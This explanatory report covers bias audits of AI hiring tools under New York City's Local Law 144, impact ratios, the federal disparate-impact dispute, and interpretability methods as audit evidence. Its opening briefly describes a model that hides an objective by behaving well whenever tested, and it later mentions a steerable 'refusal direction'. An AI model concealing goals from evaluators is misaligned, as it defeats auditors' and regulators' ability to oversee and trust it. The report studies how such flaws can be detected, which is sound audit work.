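# Bias Audits of AI Models, and Interpretability as Evidence in Safety Audits

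## What bias audits, safety audits and interpretability tools are

A bias audit examines whether an AI system treats groups defined by race, sex or another protected trait differently, or produces different results for them. A safety audit is an independent examination of whether a model could cause severe harm, and whether the developer's safeguards work and its claims are true. Regulators have several years of experience with bias audits. New York City, for example, requires them for automated hiring tools. Laws requiring safety audits of the most capable models are only now appearing. Interpretability is research into how AI models arrive at their outputs. Some interpretability tools read or change the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and researchers have proposed these tools as a new source of evidence for auditors.

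A regulator can already require a test of whether a hiring tool favours one group. Could it also require an inspection of a model's internals to check that the model is safe?

Checking a hiring tool for bias largely means counting who gets through. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that outside testing is often adequate for this, but they object to relying on it for claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. If a model has a hidden objective but behaves well whenever it is tested, its test record will look the same as that of a model without one, and more tests of the same kind will not distinguish them. Examining the models' internals might, but Seth and Sankarapu doubt that interpretability is mature enough to close the gap on its own.

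### What makes an examination an audit

People use the word "audit" for almost any test of an AI system, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from evaluations and verification. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as the amount of computing power a company says it used in training. In an audit, which can include both, a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims so that other people can trust them.

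The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the general reference on auditing, *Guidelines for auditing management systems*. The 2018 edition defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and comparing it with stated criteria. The 2026 edition, which replaced it, lists statutory and regulatory requirements among the possible criteria.

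A researcher who runs a model through a thousand questions and publishes the score has done an evaluation, not an audit. An audit requires a standard set in advance, an examiner independent of whoever built the model, and a conclusion that a customer, a regulator or a court can rely on. Companies do run internal audits, and these can improve a product before release. But Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders tend not to find them credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

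Audits also differ in whether they examine a model or a whole system. A model is a trained network that turns an input into an output. A system includes the model and everything around it. In a hiring tool, that might include software that extracts text from résumés, the instructions given to the model, a cut-off score and a recruiter who can override the result. The model itself could be unbiased while the text-extraction software garbles résumés in formats common among foreign applicants. The system would then be biased, and examining the model alone would not reveal why.

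Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error." In safety work, the whole includes the company that built the model, since a model can do harm inside that company without ever reaching the public. Interpretability tools examine the model, so their findings can only be one part of an audit.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and each calls for different evidence. For example, a company might use a model to score résumés from 0 to 100 and interview everyone who scores above 70.

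If the model takes ten points off whenever a résumé shows that the applicant is a woman, that is disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. If the model instead ignores sex but takes ten points off for any career gap longer than a year, it may still cause disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking practice produces worse results for one protected group. For example, if more women than men have taken such gaps to raise children, the company might interview 50 of every 100 men who apply but only 30 of every 100 women.

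An auditor can find disparate impact by counting outcomes, without knowing how the model works. Disparate treatment depends on the reason for a decision. An auditor can sometimes infer that reason from outside the model, for example by changing only the name on a résumé, and examining the model's internals might also reveal it.

A gap in outcomes has never been enough by itself to decide a case. Knappenberger (2026) explains in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, the applicant had to show a significant statistical disparity and the specific policy that caused it. The employer could answer that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, but the applicant could still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

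This law is now unsettled. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment were unconstitutional because they allowed liability for effects alone. It said the law covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. By October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which is responsible for the guidelines, had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Law360's *Employment Authority* reported that a case on disparate-impact liability was also on its way to the Supreme Court.

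If the Justice Department's view prevails, outcome counts will be less decisive than they used to be, and evidence about why a tool made its decisions could matter more. Whether anything inside a model could count as evidence of an employer's intent is a separate question.

### What an auditor gets to see

How much an audit can establish depends on the access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the main kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect and change the model's weights (the numbers fixed during training) and its internal activity, and can train the model further to see what hidden abilities appear. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between, where the auditor sees some internal information.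 A developer can also let auditors run any analysis they like on its servers without letting them copy the weights, which gives most of the benefit of white-box access with less risk of a leak.

In black-box testing, one bad output proves that a flaw exists, but auditors cannot prove that a flaw is absent because they cannot try every input. They also cannot always tell which part of a system produced a result. When a chatbot declines a dangerous request, for example, a black-box auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter caught the request. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning.

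Auditors can also use evidence from outside the model, such as source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. Casper and colleagues call access to this evidence "outside-the-box" access. Brundage and colleagues would add governance records and interviews with staff. Knowing that an unrepresentative group of people rated the model's answers during training, for example, helps an auditor decide which social biases to test for.

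None of this requires understanding the model's inner workings. Verma and colleagues stress that a system can be auditable without being explainable, provided auditors have the records and access they need. So the case for interpretability has to be that it helps auditors find things they would miss with other kinds of access.

### Reading a model's activations

The interpretability tools discussed in this report come mostly from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a neural network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field, and most of the technical points below come from it.

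A network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the activation, which has thousands of entries in a large language model. Single entries usually respond to several unrelated things, so one entry rarely stands for just "female" or "career gap". Researchers have had more success with directions, which are particular mixtures of the entries. A concept direction is a direction in the space of activations along which a concept, such as gender, varies.

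A toy case shows what this means. Imagine a résumé model whose activation has only two numbers. Women's résumés produce (7, 1) on average and men's produce (1, −7). The difference between these averages is (6, 8), and scaling it to length one gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To read gender off a new résumé, multiply each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction, and add the results:

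| Résumé | Activation | Reading along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average woman's | (7, 1) | 4.2 + 0.8 = 5 |
| Average man's | (1, −7) | 0.6 − 5.6 = −5 |
| New, with no name on it | (6, −2) | 3.6 − 1.6 = 2 |

The new résumé falls on the women's side, even though it has no name on it. The model has detected the applicant's gender from something else in the text, perhaps a sports club or a turn of phrase.

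A probe automates this. Researchers collect activations, label each one with the concept of interest, and train a simple classifier to predict the label. Probes take little compute, but they detect only the concepts researchers chose to look for, and they show only correlation. If a probe can predict gender from a résumé model's activations, the model encodes that information but may not use it.

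A negative result can be informative too. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's internals whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any set of answers that showed none. This is a good argument, but it depends on the quality of the classifier, and some models represent some concepts in ways that a simple linear probe would miss.

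Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts without naming them in advance. They train this second, smaller network to break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and to rebuild the original activations from those features. People or another AI model then try to label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

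The labels given to features can mislead. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that a feature that seems to stand for a concept may not activate in some cases where the concept is plainly present. Rebuilding activations from features also loses information. When researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

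### Changing the activations

Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by intervening in its computation. Ablation removes something from that computation. In the toy case, the new résumé had a reading of 2, so the auditor subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from its activation, which leaves (4.8, −3.6) and a reading of zero. If the résumé's score then rises by ten points, the gender information was lowering it. Steering adds or subtracts a chosen amount of a direction to push the model's behaviour one way. Subtracting 4 × (0.6, 0.8) would move the reading from 2 to −2, well onto the men's side.

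These methods work on real models at least sometimes. For example, Sharkey and colleagues cite the discovery of a "refusal direction" in chat models that causally affects whether the models refuse harmful requests.

Another intervention, activation patching, swaps in activations from a different input. Researchers give a model the words "the capital of France is", replace one component's activation with the one it had for "the capital of Italy is", and check whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. They can repeat this across many components to map a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. A good circuit should reproduce the full model's behaviour on the task, contain nothing unnecessary and leave out nothing important. Sharkey and colleagues report that many published circuits do poorly at reproducing the full model's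 behaviour.

These tools differ from older methods that score the importance of each input, the best known of which are SHAP and LIME. Applied to one rejected résumé, such a method might show that the career gap lowered the score by eight points and the degree raised it by five. This can help the applicant, but it does not describe the computation between input and output, so it cannot show whether the model was using the gap as a stand-in for sex. A developer acting in bad faith can also build a model that discriminates while these explanations show no sign of it. Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, is not a white-box method either, because that reasoning is another output and does not always match how the model reached its answer.

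### What an internal finding must do to count as evidence

ISO requires audit evidence to be "relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable". A finding about a model's internals must meet four requirements to satisfy this standard.

The method should flag models that have the flaw and not flag models that don't, and someone needs to have measured how often it gets this wrong. This is hard to measure for hidden objectives because nobody has a supply of real models known to have them. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, and test the methods on those.

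The auditor also has to show that what they found causes the behaviour. A probe alone cannot show this, so Lan and colleagues advise auditors to follow probing with interventions. Interventions can also mislead. An altered activation may be unlike anything the network normally produces, in which case the model's odd behaviour proves little. And when an ablation changes nothing, a backup component may have taken over.

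Another examiner must be able to reproduce an audit's findings. Mahale (2026) writes in *Explanation Multiplicity* that "an audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion," and ISO expects auditors who work independently to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. Interpretability studies have not always met this standard. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

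Finally, the finding has to bear on a legal or regulatory criterion. No law forbids a model to represent gender, and a model that reads résumés will almost certainly do so. The finding becomes relevant to disparate treatment if the auditor can show that the representation changes who gets an interview. The criteria in safety law are less specific. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a high-risk system's output, but as Seth and Sankarapu note, the Act doesn't specify how accurate the interpretation must be or how to check it.

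## Comparing outcomes between groups: the bias audit required by law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) is much more specific than the EU's requirement that overseers "correctly interpret" a system's output. For bias audits, the law and its accompanying rules set out which groups an auditor must compare, how to do the arithmetic and what the employer has to publish. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

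Under the law's basic requirement, an employer or employment agency may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Most of the detail concerns what counts as a tool, an auditor and an examination.

### Which tools need an audit

The law applies to tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, category, ranking or recommendation about a candidate. It does not cover spam filters, calculators, spreadsheets, or software that only transcribes an interview or converts a résumé from a PDF.

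The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Small changes in weighting can therefore decide whether the law applies. Suppose an employer ranks candidates by giving 40% weight to a tool's score, 30% to an interview and 30% to a work sample. The tool needs an audit, but it would no longer need one if the employer changed the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, even though the score could still determine who gets the job.

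A tool that only screens people for interviews needs an audit too, even if humans make every final decision. But an employer can use a tool without an audit to search a bank of résumés and invite people to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job. The audit requirement covers only jobs with a link to the city, such as an office there where the employee works at least part of the time.

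### Who can do the audit, and with what data

An auditor is not independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, they also can't work for the vendor or for an employer that wants to use the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either. The city does not approve or license auditors. A vendor can arrange an audit of its own product and share it with customers, but the employer is still responsible for making sure a valid audit exists.

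Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real candidates. Several employers can pool their records, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data, but a first-time user can rely entirely on other employers' data.

Pooling data from several employers gives auditors larger samples, but it can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. The first advances 50 men and 30 women. The second advances 50 men and 60 women. Together they advance 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, which looks fairly even despite the large gap at the first employer.

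If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data instead. The published summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and how they obtained it. The enforcing agency's guidance on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), sets no standard for statistical significance and no requirements for test data, so auditors have to decide both for themselves.

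The agency forbids auditors to guess an applicant's race or sex from other information, whether by hand or with software. This avoids one source of error, but it limits the audit to people whose race and sex are on record. The auditor must report how many people the calculations leave out. In a sample audit in the city's rules, the tables cover about 2,570 applicants and leave out another 250.

### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

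When a tool selects candidates or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates two numbers for each group:

- **Selection rate** = people in the group who move forward ÷ people in the group who applied
- **Impact ratio** = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women move forward, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The men's is 1, as it always is for the group with the highest selection rate.

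Some tools only give scores and leave the choice to a recruiter. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose three men scored 60, 80 and 95, and three women scored 40, 55 and 70. The median of all six scores is 65. Two of the three men and one of the three women scored above it, so the women's impact ratio is ⅓ ÷ ⅔ = 0.5.

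The scoring rate measures what share of a group is in the top half, but not what share is near the top. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, both scoring rates are 0.5 and both impact ratios are 1. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the recruiter interviews only those 20, no women get an interview.

The auditor must do these calculations for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of the two. The combinations matter because biases can cancel out in the totals. For example, a tool might advance these shares of four groups of equal size:

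| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Black | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Comparing men with women gives an impact ratio of 1, and so does comparing Black with white applicants. The disparity appears only when applicants are grouped by both sex and race, because white women and Black men advance at two-thirds the rate of white men and Black women.

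The city took its categories from the EEO-1, a form on which US employers report the race and sex of their workers to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The form has no categories for age or disability, so an audit can meet the law's minimum without examining either. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) voted two to one to propose abolishing the form. The law firm Seyfarth noted that the commission still had to consider public comments and issue a final rule. Local Law 144 defines its groups as those that employers are "required" to report, so the city might have to write its own definition if the federal requirement ends.

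### Very small groups

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact-ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the group's size, its selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for leaving it out.

The city's sample audit shows why this exception exists. White men had the highest selection rate in the table of combinations, with 215 of 412 (52.2%) moving forward. Of 17 Native American women, 7 (41.2%) moved forward, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.789, the lowest in the table. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90, higher than the ratios of ten other groups.

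A ratio based on 17 people is not very informative, but the exception also means that the audit least protects the groups with the least data. An employer could use a tool for years without anyone calculating an impact ratio for Native American women.

### Publication, notice and penalties

Before using the tool, the employer has to post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, or link to one. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. It must stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

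An employer must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use such a tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough for job applicants. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation, if one is available, but the law doesn't require the employer to offer an alternative process. Candidates can also find out what type of data the tool uses and where that data comes from.

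The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) reported that the city's penalty schedule starts at $375. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so using one for 30 days could cost up to $500 + 29 × $1,500 = $44,000. Failing to give notice is a further violation. New York's state comptroller found in 2025 that the city had enforced the law weakly.

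Local Law 144 does not penalize a bad result, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 for women and keep using the tool without violating that law. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, and the city refers discrimination complaints to its Commission on Human Rights. Local Law 144 adds a public number that applicants, journalists and lawyers can follow up on.

### The four-fifths rule

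Readers of these audits often look for impact ratios below 0.8. That threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. In the version the EEOC (2024) enforces, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate will "generally be regarded" as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact.

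The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserve attention. A gap too small to violate the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruitment drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at how the same procedure worked elsewhere.

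Under the federal guidelines, agencies first check the whole hiring process for disparate impact, and if they find none, they usually don't examine the individual steps. Suppose a résumé tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and recruiters then hire ten people of each sex. Men and women were hired at the same 10% rate, so federal agencies would usually take no action against the employer. An audit under New York City's Local Law 144 measures the tool's own selection rates, so it would report an impact ratio of 0.6 for women.

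### When a significance test disagrees

An impact ratio measures the size of a gap but takes no account of how many people were involved. A significance test asks how easily chance could have produced the gap. One common version divides the difference between two selection rates by the amount that difference would typically vary by chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. In the earlier example, where 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women were selected, the difference is 0.10 and the combined rate is 0.45. The denominator is about 0.070, so z is about 1.4. Researchers usually call a gap significant when z is above 1.96, because a gap at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time if both groups had the same chance of selection. A gap at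 least as large as the one in this example would appear about 16% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

The same formula gives very different answers for similar impact ratios. The last two rows of this table use figures from the city's sample audit:

| Groups compared | Impact ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 men, 40 of 100 women | 0.80 | 1.4 | No | No |
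| 500 of 1,000 men, 400 of 1,000 women | 0.80 | 4.5 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 of 10,000 men, 4,800 of 10,000 women | 0.96 | 2.8 | No | Yes |
| 215 of 412 white men, 95 of 226 Black men | 0.81 | 2.5 | No | Yes |
| 215 of 412 white men, 7 of 17 Native American women | 0.79 | 0.9 | Yes | No |

Someone who applied only the four-fifths rule to the city's example would be concerned about the 17 Native American women but not the 226 Black men, even though the evidence of a real difference is much stronger for the Black men.

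With small samples, the four-fifths rule raises many false alarms. If an employer tossed a coin to decide on each of 20 men and 20 women, one sex would have an impact ratio below 0.8 nearly half the time. With very large samples, the significance test flags gaps too small to matter much. A difference between selection rates of 50% and 48% is probably real when 20,000 people have applied, but whether it is practically significant is a matter of judgement.

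When an audit compares 14 combinations of race and sex, one group will have the highest rate partly by luck, and the rules measure every other group against it. Some gaps will look significant even if the tool treats everyone alike. A careful auditor would correct for the number of comparisons, but Local Law 144 doesn't require a significance test.

### What other bias laws require

Other jurisdictions have mostly not copied New York City's audit. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 1, 2026, that make it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group. The amendments also ban using zip codes as a stand-in for such a group. Employers must tell workers when they use AI in these decisions, but the state has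 postponed the rules on how to do so. Illinois does not require employers to count outcomes, as Local Law 144 does, but employers there can be liable for them. Local Law 144 attaches no liability to the results of its count.

California also relies on its general discrimination law. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) explains that employers in the state remain responsible for discriminatory decisions that AI made or heavily influenced. State regulations that took effect in October 2025 do not require bias testing, but they allow courts to consider whether an employer did any, and how good it was. A Connecticut law takes a similar approach, and its rules on hiring tools start in October 2027. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that using an automated tool will not be a defence to a discrimination claim there, but that courts may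 consider evidence of testing. These rules give employers a reason to test, though a test that finds a problem could also become evidence against them.

A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. Insurers must assess whether they are doing so and report to the state's insurance commissioner.

The EU's AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. High-risk uses include hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. The Act sets no impact ratio or other threshold. Checking data can catch a problem before a system is used, but it cannot replace checking outcomes, because a model can learn a biased rule from data in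 which every group is well represented.

These EU duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and insurance, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

| Law | Who must test | What they must examine | What follows from a bad result | Status |
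|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies, through an independent auditor | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Publication, but no required change | In force |
| Illinois employment amendments | Nobody | No set measure | Liability if the AI's effect is discriminatory | In force since January 2026; rules on notice postponed |
| California employment rules | Nobody | No set measure | Liability under general discrimination law; testing can count as evidence | In force since October 2025 |
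| Connecticut SB5 | Nobody | No set measure | Liability under general discrimination law; testing can count as evidence | Rules on hiring tools start in October 2027 |
| Colorado insurance law | Insurers | Unfair discrimination from outside data and algorithms | The insurer may not use them in that way | In force |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Bias in training, validation and testing data | The provider must act to prevent and reduce it | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

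Only New York City requires an independent auditor to count outcomes by group and publish the results. Elsewhere, whether an employer tests for bias in hiring depends mainly on how much it fears a discrimination claim. In the United States, the federal government is trying to make such claims harder to win.

### The federal dispute over disparate impact

The federal retreat began in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order's stated goal was to end the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations on discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. In February 2026 EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel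 whether the commission's approach to disparate impact in employment was constitutional.

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, issued by the Office of Legal Counsel in June 2026, starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. The Office argued that if employers can be liable for unequal results alone, they will make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits, and that the government may not pressure them to do what it could not do itself.

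Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to choose firefighters for promotion, and white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis for believing it would have lost such a claim.

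The Office would keep Title VII's disparate-impact provisions, but only to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, which statistics could still help to prove. On this reading, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job. The applicant, who already has to identify the practice that caused the gap, must also prove that an alternative would work equally well with less disparate impact.

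A résumé-scoring tool with an impact ratio of 0.6 would be much easier to defend under this standard. The Uniform Guidelines call for the employer to produce a study showing that the tool's scores relate to job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" requirements for documenting one common type of study, and concluded that the law does not allow such a burden. If the Office is right, a plausible account of why the scores are useful might be enough.

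Opponents reply that Congress and the Supreme Court have already settled the matter. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs where neither predicted performance, and these requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the law was aimed at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives for them. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The National Women's Law Center (2026) argues that the Office ignored more than fifty years of settled law and what Congress intended in 1991.

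The wording of the 1991 law helps the opponents because it does not mention intent. A practice is unlawful if it "causes a disparate impact" and the employer cannot show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. *Griggs* also supports them, since the Court ruled against the company despite the finding that it had not meant to discriminate. The Office answers that this finding was doubtful, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect.

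The Office has a stronger argument about where the Supreme Court may be heading. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court held that a part of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress had also written in terms of results, applies only when circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office wants courts to treat Title VII the same way. Lawyers and scholars interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* see the memo as groundwork for asking the Court to revisit *Griggs*.

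For now, the memo changes what federal agencies do more than it changes the law. It does not bind courts, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that private lawsuits and state-law claims can continue. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders have warned that relying on the memo would be risky for employers. In its published agenda, the EEOC projected that it would withdraw its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The National Law Review notes that this would not change how the other federal agencies interpret the Guidelines.

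States can set their own standards in the meantime, and some have strengthened their disparate-impact laws. Illinois's ban on AI with discriminatory effects came into force eight months after the executive order, and Connecticut passed its law in 2026.

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios but does not make them liable for low ones, so it is not directly at issue. However, the Office of Legal Counsel also argues that if an employer responds to those ratios with a change meant to alter the racial balance, the change is intentional discrimination, even if it looks neutral. Suppose an audit shows that a tool advances too few Black applicants, and the employer removes zip codes from the data to change the racial balance. By the Office's reasoning, this could violate Title VII, even though an employer in Illinois may have to do it to comply with state law.

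## What outcome comparisons have missed

Local Law 144 relies on publicity rather than penalties for bad results, so it can work only if people can find the audits and trust their numbers. Researchers who looked for the audits had trouble doing both.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public list, so they spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some organisations had overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy. They collected 116 audits, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of them use software to track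 applicants, and such software often includes automated screening.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. The students did this in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The searches and a follow-up survey turned up 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

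The other 253 were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. An employer that has published no audit may use no automated tool, may give the tool's score slightly less weight than the interview, or may never have heard of the law. It may also have paid for an audit and kept the results private, which is illegal if the tool is covered. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so they can't count the employers that are breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

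The option not to publish also affects which results the public sees. The 18 audits included duplicates. The 13 distinct reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. These results may not be typical. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in the city.

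Employers have a clear incentive to hide a bad result. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a missing audit at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. The auditors' accounts can't show how often employers hide results, because nobody else can see those audits, but they are a good reason not to treat the published ratios as a fair sample.

In the larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386, because a single audit can report more than 20 ratios and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. The low ratios all appeared when auditors grouped applicants by race, or by race and sex together, and none appeared when they grouped applicants by sex alone.

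### When the applicant's sex or race is unknown

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered those who had. Auditors are not allowed to guess the missing information, so they leave these people out of the calculation.

Leaving them out can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. It also rejects 20 people who did not state their sex. The true ratio depends on who they were:

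| The 20 unknown applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 50 of 100 (50%) | 45 of 120 (37.5%) | 0.75 |
| Ten men, ten women | 50 of 110 (45.5%) | 45 of 110 (40.9%) | 0.90 |
| All men | 50 of 120 (41.7%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 1.00 |

In the last row women have the higher rate, and it is the men whose ratio falls below 1, to 0.93.

Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for every audit that disclosed how many people it had left out. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

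s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

The lower limit is calculated by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to this group and that the tool rejected every one. Dividing this limit by the reported rate of the most-selected group gives the lowest possible impact ratio. For 70% of the published ratios, the lowest possible value was below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that such an extreme case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share below 0.8 fell to 28%.

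The two percentages measure how much the published ratios depend on people the auditors left out, not how many tools are biased. For the smallest groups, the ratios depend almost entirely on those people. If an audit covers 15 Native Hawaiian applicants and leaves out 1,000 people of unknown race, the group's ratio could be nearly anything.

Auditors could easily narrow the range, because the employer knows how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. In the example, the tool rejected all 20, so the upper limit, which assumes it selected them all, can't be right. But Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to report how many unknown applicants the tool selected.

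### Audits with invented or borrowed data

Auditors used test data in place of real hiring records in 16% of the reports. For another 9%, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell what kind of data the auditor had used. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores will show no bias except by chance, whatever the tool does. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

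The rest used records of real applicants, but it was often unclear whether the records were the employer's own. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from HireVue, a large vendor of hiring software, and these audits seemed to report results from the same analyses. This may be legal, since the law allows employers to pool their data. But someone applying to JetBlue could not learn from its audit how the tool had treated JetBlue's applicants.

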